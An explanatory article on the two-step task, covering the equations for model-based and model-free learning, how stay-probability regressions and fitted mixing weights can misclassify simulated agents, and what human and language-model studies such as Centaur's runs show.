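# Model-based and model-free choice in language models, and how two-group behaviour is diagnosed

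## Two ways of learning from reward and the task that separates them

In reinforcement learning, a person, animal or program tries an action, gets a reward or doesn't, and chooses a little differently the next time. Psychologists distinguish two broad ways of doing this. Model-free learning repeats actions that were rewarded before. Model-based learning uses knowledge of where actions lead to work out which of them should be rewarded next. In most situations the two lead to the same choice, so finding out which one a learner is using requires a situation in which they lead to different choices. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) built such a situation into a short game now called the two-step task.

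Large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, have since played the same game. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of them, Centaur, which was trained on human choices. Centaur's runs, each a complete pass through the task, form two groups. How much we can learn from two groups of runs about the way a model chooses depends on what the game measures, which depends on what the two strategies are.

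### Repeating and planning

An action's value is the amount of reward the learner expects from it. A model-free strategy raises or lowers this value based on the reward that followed the action, without using knowledge of where actions lead. A model-based strategy works out the value from where the action is likely to lead and how much reward to expect there. The "model" in both names is a map of the task, not a language model.

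Suppose someone takes the number 12 bus to work, and roadworks divert it past a very good bakery, where they get breakfast. A model-free learner would like the number 12 a bit more and take it again tomorrow. A model-based learner would recall that the 12 almost never goes down that street but the number 7 does every day, and would take the 7.

Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, liken model-free values to a look-up table that trial and error fills in. Looking up a value is quick, but when the world changes, outdated entries stay wrong until new experience corrects them. Model-based planning takes more computation at the moment of choice, but one new fact about a destination immediately changes the value of every action that leads there. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, shows this trade-off in a small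 simulated grid world, where the planning agent needed less experience to find a good route but much more computing time per attempt.

The older test for telling the two apart is outcome devaluation. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version with two levers. An animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and the other lever for pellets of another. The experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness in a different setting, and afterwards offers both levers again without delivering any food. An animal that looks ahead to the outcome avoids the lever that used to deliver the flavour now paired with illness, while an animal that relies on stored values presses both levers equally, since nothing bad has ever followed a press. Devaluation happens only once per experiment, so Daw and colleagues wanted a task that repeated the same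 challenge trial after trial.

### The game

Their 17 participants lay in a brain scanner and chose between Tibetan characters that led to coloured screens. The cover story that Binz and colleagues call canonical is about space travel instead. Each trial starts with a choice between two spaceships, X and Y. The chosen ship flies to one of two planets, Red or Blue. Each planet has two aliens, and the player picks one to trade with. The alien hands over treasure or junk, and the trial ends.

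Ship X always has a 70% chance of flying to Red and a 30% chance of flying to Blue, and Ship Y has the reverse. Each ship's more likely trip is called its common transition, and the other its rare transition. Each alien has its own chance of giving treasure, which takes a small random step after every trial (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.025) and bounces back whenever it reaches 0.25 or 0.75. Over 100 trials a typical drift would be about 0.25, or half the permitted range, so the best alien early in a run may well be the worst one later, and the player has to keep learning.

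Participants in the 2011 study completed 50 practice trials with other symbols, then 201 trials of the task. Daw and colleagues told them that each first option led mostly to one of the two places and that this would not change, but did not tell them which option led where. The written spaceship version in the supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* includes similar information. It also includes advice that players who want a particular alien should pick the ship most likely to reach that alien's planet, which is close to an instruction to plan.

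The rare transitions distinguish the two kinds of learner. If ship X takes the player to Blue, which it rarely does, and an alien there hands over treasure, a model-free learner should favour ship X, while a model-based learner should favour ship Y because it goes to Blue more often. After a common transition followed by treasure, both would choose the same ship again.

In the original game, planning earns no more treasure than model-free learning. Akam and colleagues simulated both kinds of agent with settings tuned to earn as much as possible, and the model-free agent found treasure on 55.8% of trials, against 55.7% for the model-based one and 50% for choosing at random. Kool and colleagues also found that planning gave no advantage across a wide range of learning rates and levels of randomness in choice. Researchers therefore have to distinguish the two strategies by the pattern of choices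 rather than by total treasure.

### Values and choices as equations

The standard equations, as Kool and colleagues set them out, start with the aliens, about which both strategies learn in the same way. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the current value of alien $a$ on planet $s$, and let the reward $r$ be 1 for treasure and 0 for junk. After a trade,

$$\delta = r - Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta .$$

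The difference $\delta$ is the reward prediction error, which is how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves towards the latest outcome.

The strategies part ways over the ships. In its simplest form, the model-free strategy applies the same update to the ship that the player took:

$$Q_{MF}(X) \leftarrow Q_{MF}(X) + \alpha\,\bigl(r - Q_{MF}(X)\bigr).$$

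No planet appears in this formula, so it makes no difference where the ship landed. The model-based strategy stores no value for the ships at all. It computes one when a choice comes up, by multiplying the chance of reaching each planet by the value of the best alien there:

$$Q_{MB}(X) = 0.7\,\max_a Q(\text{Red},a) + 0.3\,\max_a Q(\text{Blue},a),$$

with 0.7 and 0.3 changing places for ship Y. The maximum is there because a player who has landed can pick the better of the two aliens. The formula takes the transition chances as known.

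People may well do some of both, so the model that researchers usually fit to choices blends the two values with a mixing weight $w$:

$$Q_{net} = w\,Q_{MB} + (1-w)\,Q_{MF}.$$

A weight of 0 is purely model-free and a weight of 1 purely model-based. Finally, the softmax rule turns values into a probability of choosing:

$$P(X) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_{net}(X)}}{e^{\beta Q_{net}(X)} + e^{\beta Q_{net}(Y)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(Q_{net}(X)-Q_{net}(Y))}} .$$

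The probability of choosing each ship depends only on the difference in value between the two. The slope $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference affects the choice. At 0, both ships are equally likely to be chosen, and at very large values, the higher-valued ship is chosen nearly every time.

### One trial, worked through

Suppose a player has every value at 0.5, a learning rate of 0.5 and a slope of 5. The learning rate and slope are realistic, since the medians Daw and colleagues fitted to their participants' choices were 0.54 for the first-stage learning rate and 5.19 for the first-stage slope. The player boards ship X, which makes a rare trip to Blue, where an alien gives the player treasure.

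The prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Adding half of that to the alien's value raises it to 0.75, which is now the best value on Blue. Red's best value is still 0.5. The model-free value of ship X rises to 0.75 in the same way, while that of ship Y, which wasn't chosen, stays at 0.5. The model-based values are 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 for X and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675 for Y.

| Strategy | Value of X | Value of Y | Chance of choosing X again |
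|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free (w = 0) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Equal blend (w = 0.5) | 0.6625 | 0.5875 | 0.59 |
| Model-based (w = 1) | 0.575 | 0.675 | 0.38 |

The model-free learner probably stays with X and the planner probably switches to Y. With these settings, the planner still boards X again on more than a third of such occasions, so a single trial is very weak evidence of which learner is choosing. The equal blend also leans towards staying, because the treasure moved the model-free values further apart (a gap of 0.25) than the model-based ones (a gap of 0.10). The model-based gap is smaller because even the planner's preferred ship misses Blue 30% of the time. On this trial, the two ships have equal value only at a model-based weight of about 0.71.

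The full model of Daw and colleagues also has a parameter, λ, that controls how much the final reward directly affects the value of the first choice. The worked trial assumes λ = 1. At their median λ of 0.57, the value of ship X would rise only to about 0.64. At λ = 0, it would not change on this trial, because the model-free learner would update the ship's value toward the alien's value before the trade, and both were 0.5.

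### How a language model takes part

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To have it play, a researcher writes out the instructions and the history so far, ending where the name of a ship should come next. A program draws one of the two names according to the model's probabilities, randomly draws where the ship lands, and adds both to the text. It then draws the choice of alien from the model's probabilities and the treasure outcome at random, and adds these too. The longer text becomes the input for the next trial.

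The history can take different forms. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), a set of psychology experiments for language models, gave each model a travel log of a game lasting only 20 days. The log listed which ship the model had boarded, how many days ago, where it had arrived and what the alien had given it. Binz and colleagues write the whole session as one running transcript, which for the two-step task can be as long as a person's session. The spaceship data in their supplement come from 139 people and 55,878 choices, which is 402 choices each, or two in each of 201 trials.

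None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed. If a model boards ship Y more often after treasure on Blue, the treasure can only have affected its choices by appearing in the text. Computer scientists call this in-context learning, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as learning that happens while the model is in use, with no update to its parameters. Unlike a person, who arrives with a history and leaves the session changed by it, a language model starts every run from the same weights, so any difference between two runs must come from the text or the random draws. The equations above can describe the model's choices well without describing how it computes them, so a running value for ship X may not exist anywhere inside the model.

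A model's choices also depend on the sampling method. Researchers often set the "temperature", which controls how random the draw is, to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable option. Coda-Forno and colleagues did so in all their experiments. At this setting, a model that gives ship X a probability of 0.59 boards it every time, just as it would if the probability were 0.99.

### Predicting a person and playing alone

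Researchers use the task with language models in two different ways. In one-step-ahead prediction, the text contains a real person's choices and outcomes up to some point, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next choice. The usual score is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, averaged over choices. Lower scores are better. A model that gives staying a probability of 0.78 scores 0.25 if the person stayed and 1.51 if the person switched, while a model that gives each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69 either way. Researchers then add the person's actual choice to the text before the next prediction, so the model's errors don't accumulate.

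In open-loop simulation, the model plays the whole task by itself, with its own earlier choices fed back to it. A slight tendency to repeat the last ship therefore affects later choices, because each repeated choice and its outcome become part of the history the model responds to. Binz and colleagues consider this "a much stronger test" than prediction, which is reasonable for questions about strategy. A real person's history reflects that person's strategy, so a model that picks up the patterns in the text can make planner-like predictions for planners and habit-like predictions for everyone else without behaving in either way when it plays by itself.

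Results from other tasks confirm that the model that performs a task best may not be the best at predicting human choices. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) gave seven openly available models a card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changes without warning. One model, Nox, sorted most accurately when playing alone (32.1% correct, against 25% for guessing), yet it predicted human choices worse than a uniform guess would. The best predictor was Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur. The gap depends partly on how the experimenter turns probabilities into actions, because Minitaur also sorted most accurately when every model took its most probable option. On a different task, a choice between two slot machines, Nox was best at both predicting human choices and playing.

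### Where two peaks can appear

A distribution with two peaks is bimodal, and choices in the two-step task can be bimodal at three levels. One is the level of whole runs, where a researcher gives each run a single score, such as its fitted $w$, and plots the scores. The runs are bimodal if most scores cluster near 0 and near 1, with few in between. A graded strategy, which blends both kinds of value to a similar degree in every run, would instead produce scores around one middle value. Binz and colleagues report their two peaks for Centaur at this level.

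A player can also change strategy within a run, for example by planning for the first hundred trials and then drifting into repeating whatever was rewarded. Akam and colleagues note a similar change in animals, whose learned actions often start out sensitive to devaluation and can lose that sensitivity with long training. Daw and colleagues fitted one constant weight per person and found no significant drift towards habit over their 201 trials. Where such a shift does occur, a constant weight averages over it. If a hundred runs all switched strategy halfway, their scores would cluster around a single intermediate peak, even though no run blended the two strategies at any moment.

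The remaining level is the probability behind a single choice. A player who repeats ship X on 59% of trials like the worked one may have a 0.59 probability of repeating it each time. The same share would result if the probability were 0.78 on a little over half of those trials and 0.38 on the rest, as if the player switched between the two pure strategies from trial to trial. A researcher can often read this probability directly from a language model, but with people sees only which ship they took and has to infer the probability from many trials.

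That reading can differ a good deal from the behaviour. In another of Hou's tests, where the better of two slot machines changes from time to time, Minitaur chose the same machine on all 800 trials, while its probability for that machine ranged from 0.56 to 0.93. Always taking the most probable option can hide variation in this way, and it can also create a division that the probabilities lack. On the worked trial, a player at temperature zero stays with ship X if the mixing weight is below about 0.71 and switches if it is above. If a set of runs had weights spread smoothly around 0.71, this rule would split them into two groups that make opposite choices.

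## How choices are scored, tested on agents whose strategy is known

A researcher needs to score each run before judging whether a set of runs forms two groups. The score can come from a table of how often the player repeats a choice, from a regression on the previous trial, or from a fit of the learning equations to the whole run. Psychologists developed these scores for people, whose real strategies are unknown. A simulated agent's strategy is known because a programmer wrote it, so a score that indicates a different strategy is wrong. Such tests have found several ways a model-free agent can look like a planner, and at least one way a planner can look model-free.

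### The table of four stay probabilities

The simplest score uses only the previous trial. The researcher sorts trials into four groups by outcome (treasure or junk) and transition (common or rare), then calculates each group's stay probability, which is how often the player boards the same ship on the next trial.

The table below gives them for three agents with the same starting values, learning rate and slope as in the earlier worked trial. Each planet has only one alien, to keep the sums symmetrical. If a planet had two equally good aliens, junk from one would leave the planner's preferences unchanged, because the planner counts only the best alien and the other would have kept its value.

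| Last trial | Model-free (w = 0) | Equal blend (w = 0.5) | Model-based (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure, common transition | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Treasure, rare transition | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Junk, common transition | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Junk, rare transition | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

The planner tends to choose the same ship again when a rare transition leads to junk. If ship X makes a rare trip to Blue and the player gets junk there, Blue looks worse, which favours X because it usually goes elsewhere.

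### A regression on the previous trial

A logistic regression puts the same four numbers into a form that allows statistical tests. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, write it as

$$p_{stay} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-(b_0 + b_r x_r + b_t x_t + b_{rt}\, x_r x_t)\right]},$$

where $x_r$ is +1 after treasure and −1 after junk, and $x_t$ is +1 after a common transition and −1 after a rare one. The constant $b_0$ is the player's general tendency to repeat a ship, whatever happened. The coefficient $b_r$ is the effect of reward, and a positive value marks model-free choice. The coefficient $b_t$ is the effect of the transition by itself, which in the standard game should be about zero for either strategy. The interaction $b_{rt}$ measures how far the effect of reward depends on the transition. It is positive when the player tends to stay after treasure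 on a common trip and after junk on a rare one, so it marks model-based choice.

For the agents in the table, the model-free one has $b_r = 1.25$ and the planner has $b_{rt} = 0.5$, with every other coefficient at zero. The equal blend has $b_r = 0.625$ and $b_{rt} = 0.25$. Its reward effect is two and a half times as large as its interaction even though it weights both strategies equally, so the ratio of the two coefficients is not the balance between strategies. *Model-Based Planning Deficits in Compulsivity Are Linked to Faulty Neural Representations* reports a reward effect of 0.55 and an interaction of 0.20 in humans. Assuming the same coding, this is close to the ratio for the equal blend, although the larger reward effect makes choice look mostly model-free. The constant in that study was 1.46, larger than either effect.

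Akam and colleagues also use a different coding, +0.5 and −0.5, where Feher da Silva and Hare use +1 and −1. For the same behaviour, the ±0.5 coding makes every coefficient except the constant twice as large.

### Fitting the learning equations, with one weight or two

The table and the regression leave out everything before the last trial, although a learner's values depend on many earlier trials. Fitting the blended model uses the whole run. A program starts with guesses for the learning rate, the slope, the mixing weight $w$ and any other parameters, then goes through the choices and outcomes in order and calculates the model's probability for each choice the player made. It then adjusts the guesses to make those choices as probable as possible. Kool and colleagues restarted this search 25 times per person from random starting points, because a search can get stuck at values that aren't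 the best. Their version also has two "stickiness" parameters, one for repeating the last ship and one for pressing the last key, so that simple repetition isn't counted as learning.

Many researchers now replace the single $w$ with two separate weights:

$$P(X) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-(\beta_{MB}\,\Delta_{MB} + \beta_{MF}\,\Delta_{MF})\right]},$$

where $\Delta_{MB}$ and $\Delta_{MF}$ are the differences in model-based and model-free value between ship X and ship Y. The two versions translate into each other, since $\beta_{MB} = \beta w$ and $\beta_{MF} = \beta(1-w)$, which gives

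$$w = \frac{\beta_{MB}}{\beta_{MB}+\beta_{MF}}.$$

The single weight $w$ is the model-based weight divided by the sum of the model-based and model-free weights, so two runs can have very different values of $w$ without differing much in how they plan. A player with a model-based weight of 2 and a model-free weight of 3 has a $w$ of 0.40. If the model-free weight falls to 1 and the model-based weight stays at 2, $w$ rises to 0.67. A player whose two weights are 0.10 and 0.02 has a $w$ of 0.83, which looks like strong reliance on planning, although the choices are nearly random.

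This happens with real data. *Gambling Environment Exposure Increases Temporal Discounting but Improves Model-Based Control* used separate model-based and model-free weights and found that regular slot-machine gamblers had a much lower model-free weight when they played in a gambling environment. Such a drop raises $w$ even if the model-based weight stays the same. In the stay-probability regression on the same choices, the reward-by-transition interaction did not differ significantly between the two settings.

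*No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* compared eight variants of the model, and the version with two weights fitted best. Since both versions can produce the same choices, the better fit presumably comes from their different assumptions about how parameters vary between people. The extra detail requires more parameters. The two-weight model in *Spontaneous mind wandering impairs model-based decision making* has seven, including the two weights, a slope for the second choice, separate learning rates for the two stages, and λ, the direct influence of the final reward on the first choice. Fitting the model means estimating all seven from a couple of hundred trials.

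### How a model-free agent gets a planner's interaction

Akam and colleagues simulated ten sessions of 10,000 trials for each of several agents, in the original game and in a reduced one. In the reduced game, each planet has a single alien and 80% of transitions are common. One planet is rich (treasure 80% of the time) and the other poor (20%), and they swap every 50 trials. Akam and colleagues wanted this game to reward planning because they had laboratory animals in mind, and animals tend to give up on complicated strategies that bring them little reward. The best-tuned planner found treasure on 64.9% of trials, compared with 59.4% for the best-tuned model-free agent.

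But the model-free agent, which did not use information about planets or transitions, now showed a clear reward-by-transition interaction, which would usually be taken as evidence that it was partly planning.

This happens because of the values the agent held before the trial began. The right ship is the one that usually flies to the rich planet. When the agent's values for the two ships are far apart, it has usually learned which ship is right and boards it, but when they are close together it often boards the wrong one. On the right ship, 64% of trials are common trips with treasure and 16% are rare trips with junk, so a planner would stay after 80% of trials, compared with 20% on the wrong ship. Sorting trials by outcome and transition therefore also roughly sorts them by how strongly the agent already preferred the ship it took. That earlier preference makes the agent stay more often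 after the trials where a planner would stay, even though the transition has no effect on its values.

The correction adds a variable to the regression that records whether the last choice was the right ship. With this variable included, the false interaction disappeared for the model-free agent, while the planner's shrank by about a third but remained. When the chances of treasure drifted gradually instead of swapping, a yes-or-no variable wasn't enough, and Akam and colleagues had to use the difference in treasure chances between the planets. The corrected regression also needs more data, because the new variable is correlated with the interaction it is meant to correct.

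Feher da Silva and Hare got the same false interaction in a game with the original transition chances by fixing the chance of treasure at 0.8 on one planet and 0.2 on the other. The interaction vanished when they fixed every chance of treasure at 0.5, so the inequality between the planets caused it, not the lack of drift. They also removed the interaction by adding two variables to the regression, one for which ship the player took and one for which planet it reached. This correction suits a game where the same ship is better throughout, while the variable for the right ship works where the better ship changes.

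In the original game the effect is tiny, and Akam and colleagues don't think it undermines the published human results. This is reassuring about scores averaged over many runs, but in a single run of 201 trials, chance can keep one planet ahead most of the time. A high interaction score from one run is therefore less trustworthy than the same score averaged over many.

### A planner's choices from a table of cues

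A different problem survives the corrected regression. The agents so far treat every choice of ship as the same situation. Akam and colleagues built one, which they call reward-as-cue, that treats the last trial's result as a signal for what to do next. In the reduced game it works like this:

1. At the start of a trial, the agent checks where it landed last time and what it got. There are four possibilities: treasure on Red, junk on Red, treasure on Blue and junk on Blue.
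2. For each possibility it keeps a separate value for ship X and for ship Y, eight numbers in all. It chooses a ship using the two numbers that apply.
3. After the trade, it moves the value of the ship it took towards the outcome, for that one situation only. This is the ordinary model-free update.
4. Over many trials the eight numbers settle. If either planet was equally likely to be rich beforehand, treasure on Red makes it 80% likely that Red is the rich one. Leaving aside the occasional swap, X then brings treasure about 61% of the time and Y about 39%. The agent comes to prefer X after treasure on Red and, by the same arithmetic, Y after junk on Red. For Blue the preferences are reversed.

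Suppose the agent boards X, makes a rare trip to Blue and finds treasure. After "treasure on Blue", its number for Y is higher than its number for X, so it switches to Y. A planner would do the same, but this agent has no record of which ship goes where. It also has nothing to relearn when the planets swap, because Y is the better choice after treasure on Blue in every block. With well-chosen settings, it also earned more than the ordinary model-free agents.

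A lagged regression, which estimates how events one, two, three or more trials ago affect the current choice, can identify the reward-as-cue agent. The influence of past events fades smoothly over earlier trials for a planner and for an ordinary model-free learner that updates directly from the final reward, but only the most recent trial influences the reward-as-cue agent.

A related but more sophisticated agent, the latent-state agent, passes even this test. It assumes that one planet is rich at any moment and updates the probability that it is Red or the other planet after each trial. If the probability that Red is rich starts at 50%, treasure on Red raises it to 80%. Allowing for a one-in-fifty chance that the planets swap lowers it to 79%, and a second treasure on Red raises it to about 94%. A fixed rule then chooses a ship based on which planet is more likely to be rich. The influence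 of past trials fades smoothly, the interaction has the right sign, and the agent earned about as much as the planner. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two only by comparing how well each model fitted the choices. The differences were small, especially in the original game, and the comparison used 100,000 trials per agent.

Whether the latent-state agent counts as model-free depends partly on the definition. It represents which planet is rich, which is a kind of model of the world, but it doesn't model where an action leads, the part of planning that the two-step task was designed to detect.

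Akam and colleagues doubt that most human results come from strategies like these, because people play only about 200 trials and experimenters usually explain how the ships work, which encourages planning. Neither reason justifies the same doubt about a language model trained on other people's sessions. It has had far more than 200 trials from which to learn that treasure on Blue tends to precede ship Y, and it was trained to predict the next word from recent words.

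Real behaviour can also resemble neither pure strategy nor a simple mixture of them. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* applied a lagged regression to its subjects' choices and found no significant interaction one trial back, but a clear one two or more trials back.

### How a planner's pattern changes with the game

Changing the rewards alters what planners do as well. Let $V_R$ and $V_B$ be the values of the best alien on Red and on Blue. A planner's preference for ship X depends on the difference $V_R - V_B$. A common trip to Red that ends in treasure increases this difference by $\alpha(1-V_R)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A rare trip to Blue that ends in junk increases it by $\alpha V_B$, provided the alien is still the best on its planet. The two amounts are equal only if

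$$V_R + V_B = 1.$$

Suppose that every alien gives treasure 80% of the time and the planner has learned this. With a learning rate of 0.5, the successful common trip adds 0.10 to the difference and the disappointing rare trip adds 0.40. The planner is now more likely to stay after a rare trip than after a common one, averaged over outcomes, and the transition coefficient $b_t$ turns negative. Feher da Silva and Hare show that

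$$b_t = (1 - V_R - V_B)\, b_{rt},$$

so in this generous version $b_t$ is −0.6 times the interaction. A researcher who expected only an interaction might dismiss the transition effect as noise, when in this game it is further evidence of planning. The model-free agents showed no such effect.

A planner with poor estimates of where the ships go produces another pattern. Akam and colleagues simulated one that kept updating these estimates. When it learned slowly, it behaved like any other planner. When it learned so fast that its estimates rested mostly on the latest trip, the interaction shrank, and the separate effects of reward and transition grew larger than the interaction. For example, if ship X has just flown to Blue and found treasure, this planner now believes X flies to Blue and boards it again, as a model-free learner would.

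As a remedy, Feher da Silva and Hare recommend simulating model-based and model-free agents in the exact version of the game before collecting any data. This requires few resources, and it applies equally to language-model studies that shorten the game, change the odds or rewrite the instructions.

### When planning looks like habit

The opposite mistake is also possible. When people tie their shoelaces, they make one decision to tie them and then carry out the movements without weighing up each one. Psychologists call this an action sequence. Dezfouli and Balleine had argued that action sequences could explain the apparently model-free part of human choices in the two-step task. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) set out how that would work and tested it.

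A planner can produce the model-free signature if it can choose whole sequences of actions as well as single ships. Suppose it chooses "ship X, then the left-hand alien", which means taking the left-hand alien on whichever planet the ship reaches. X makes a rare trip to Blue, and the left-hand alien there gives treasure. The planner's map of the task has only two outcomes, "treasure" and "no treasure", so it records that X-then-left led to treasure but not which planet the ship reached. When it next plans with this map, X-then-left looks better than before, so it chooses X again.

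Morris and Cushman simulated 1,000 agents of each type for 125 trials. With two endings, the purely model-based agents that used sequences showed a significant effect of reward on staying, as did agents with a model-free component. When each alien on each planet had its own ending, the effect disappeared for the agents that used sequences and remained for the others.

To get people to think of the task in this second way, the experimenters replaced treasure-or-nothing with points from −5 to 5. Classifying outcomes by amount alone would then require eleven endings and 44 drifting probabilities, which is hardly practical. The 96 participants still showed a reward effect (0.16) alongside the interaction (0.29), so sequences can't account for all of the model-free pattern. They also used sequences. After a reward, those who repeated their first choice tended to repeat their second one even when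 they had reached the other second-stage state, and they did so faster. In *Reinforcement Learning With Parsimonious Computation and a Forgetting Process*, Toyama, Katahira and Ohira (2019) reached a related conclusion. They compared models of 29 people's choices, and the results suggested that people update the values of action sequences.

The argument assumes that people don't sort the points into "good" and "bad", which would reduce the game to two outcomes again. Morris and Cushman confirmed that the tendency to stay varied with the number of points, which makes such sorting unlikely. In the original game, which has only two outcomes, a reward effect remains ambiguous.

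### Why the amount of treasure doesn't settle it

Total treasure can't replace these scores in the original game, because simulated planners earned no more than model-free agents. People who played that game in Kool and colleagues' experiment also gained almost nothing from planning, with a predicted reward rate of 0.52 at $w = 0$ and about 0.522 at $w = 1$.

Kool and colleagues trace this to five features of the game. The chances of treasure vary within a narrow range, so two aliens differ by only about 0.17 on average. The chances drift slowly enough for a model-free learner to keep up. Rare transitions sometimes send the planner to the wrong planet. The choice between ships matters much less because the player also chooses between aliens, and both strategies make that choice in the same way. An outcome of treasure or junk gives little information about how good an alien is.

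Kool and colleagues simulated all 32 combinations of fixing or not fixing each of the five features. Fixing any one of them barely strengthened the link between planning and reward, but fixing all five strengthened it about 230-fold.

The redesigned game has two pairs of spaceships, and each trial offers one pair at random. In each pair, one ship always flies to the first planet and the other to the second. Each planet has one alien, whose payout in points drifts over time. A planner who does well with a ship from one pair will favour the ship in the other pair that flies to the same planet, while a model-free learner has to learn about each pair separately. Across people, the fitted $w$ correlated with earnings at 0.55 in this game, compared with a non-significant 0.10 in the original.

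The improvement made the simpler scores less useful. In the new game, stay probabilities have much the same shape for a purely model-free agent as for a mixed one, so the researcher depends on the fitted model, which recovered the true $w$ of simulated agents only moderately well. Regression can also miss part of a change in strategy. The supplement to *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* describes 100 simulated data sets from a similar game in which agents planned more when the stakes were high. This increase in $w$ strengthened the model-based part of their choices and weakened the model-free part, but the regression detected the model-based change in 99% of the data sets and the model-free change in 9%.

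High total earnings are weak evidence of planning, even in a game that rewards it. In Akam and colleagues' reduced game, the latent-state agent earned as much as the planner, although it had no information about where the ships go.

### What more data can fix

More trials help when two strategies predict different choices but the difference is small compared with the noise. They make the estimates of $w$ more stable and compensate for the correlated variables in the corrected regression. They also help identify the reward-as-cue agent, which remembers only one trial, and can in principle distinguish a latent-state agent from a planner if the researcher compares both models. If the researcher fits only the blended model, a latent-state agent will look like a planner no matter how many trials it plays.

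Recording more information about each choice can substitute for longer runs. Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, fitted a family of planning models to simulated players, with and without response times. Fitting their fullest model to choices alone recovered only one parameter with a correlation above 0.6. Adding response times recovered five of the same parameters with correlations above 0.84, but did little to show which of several similar learning rules had produced the data. A language model has no comparable response time, but a researcher can often read its choice probabilities directly, which removes the noise from sampling individual choices.

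Researchers can easily have a language model play thousands of runs, but pooling them into one data set assumes that they all follow the same strategy. When a model's runs may form two groups, that assumption is in question, so researchers have to score each run separately, using only its own few hundred trials.

If a planner treats every treasure as the same ending, ship choices in the original task cannot show whether a reward effect comes from sequences or from model-free learning, however many are collected. The researcher also has to look at the choice of alien, or use graded points. To detect the latent-state agent without relying on small differences in fit, Akam and colleagues suggest occasionally reversing the ships' routes. After a reversal, treasure on Red becomes a reason to take Y. A planner needs to learn only the new routes, while an agent that always takes X when Red is rich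 goes to the wrong planet. *Flexibility to contingency changes distinguishes habitual and goal-directed strategies in humans* used a similar task with changing contingencies, and its participants also showed signs of both strategies.

A new game may also change the strategy it is supposed to measure. Kool and colleagues' participants had a median $w$ of 0.27 in the original game and 0.48 in the redesigned one, where planning increased reward.

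## What experiments with people show

Researchers usually compare a language model's play in the two-step task with people's, but there is no single human score to compare it with. Kool and colleagues found that the fitted weight changes with the game. It also changes with the instructions people get and with what they have practised, and it varies widely among people who play the same game with the same instructions.

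### A mixture in most participants

As a group, the 17 participants in Daw and colleagues' experiment showed both a clear reward effect, the mark of model-free choice, and a clear reward-by-transition interaction, the mark of planning. Individually, seven participants had only a reliable reward effect, three had only a reliable interaction, and seven had both.

With 201 trials per participant, a real effect can easily be too weak to count as reliable, so this pattern need not mean there are three kinds of people. The fitted weights don't suggest separate kinds either. The median $w$ was 0.39, and half the participants fell between 0.29 and 0.59, well away from both pure strategies. Daw and colleagues also estimated that the full blended model describes 48% of the population and the purely model-free one 18%, with the rest divided among a purely model-based model and two restricted versions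 of the blend.

The differences between people also seemed to appear in their brains. In participants with a higher $w$, activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to unexpected rewards, followed model-based values more closely. That would mean the spread in $w$ is not just noise from fitting the model. But the relationship was modest (r² = 0.28, in 17 people), and according to a later reanalysis, flaws in this kind of brain analysis had probably produced spurious results.

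### A story that explains the rare trips

Feher da Silva and Hare came to doubt the mixture more or less by accident. In a short essay, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they recount that they were studying habits with a two-stage task when they found negative effects of reward, which neither model-based nor model-free choice could explain. They concluded that their participants had misunderstood the game, and rewrote the instructions as a story in which events have causes.

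In one version, the player is a musician who travels by magic carpet to one of two mountains and plays the flute for genies in lamps, who may pay a gold coin. The other version uses spaceships. Both stories give a reason for the rare trips and keep the original odds. *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, a poster by Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), compared these players with the 206 people who had played the original game for Kool and colleagues. The reward-by-transition interaction was 5.9 times as large with either story as in the original game. The median $w$ was 0.76 for the 24 magic-carpet players and 0.79 for the 21 spaceship players, compared with 0.27 for the original game.

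Their full paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), argues that a weight of 0.76 need not reflect a mixture of model-based and model-free learning, because a pure planner with a wrong model of the task can produce the same score. They simulated two such planners. One believes that a particular first-stage symbol is unlucky and halves the value of whatever comes after it. The other learns at a rate of 0.8 from common trips and 0.2 from rare ones, perhaps as someone would if they thought rare trips were flukes.

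Suppose again, now for the second planner, that every value starts at 0.5, the slope is 5 and each planet has one alien. This planner repeats its ship with a probability of 0.69 after treasure on a common trip and 0.45 after treasure on a rare trip. After junk, the probabilities are 0.31 and 0.55. Treasure makes the planner more likely to stay after a common trip and less likely to stay after a rare one. Because it learns most from common trips and mostly disregards rare ones, it stays more after treasure (0.57) than after junk (0.43), averaged over the two kinds of trip. The regression gives a reward effect of 0.3 and an interaction of 0.5. An ordinary blended learner with a learning rate of 0.5 would have the same ratio of reward effect to interaction at a $w$ of about 0.81, which is close to the story groups' medians, even though the second planner does no model-free learning.

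That shows only what could happen. Better evidence that people do plan with a mistaken map comes from the spaceship game, in which different first-stage pictures could have the same meaning. A model-free learner credits the option it chose, so a reward should have less effect on the next choice when the pictures change. Feher da Silva and Hare found about the same effect whether or not the pictures changed. Players who applied the reward to the new pictures must have known what the pictures meant, which suggests that they were planning with a mistaken map.

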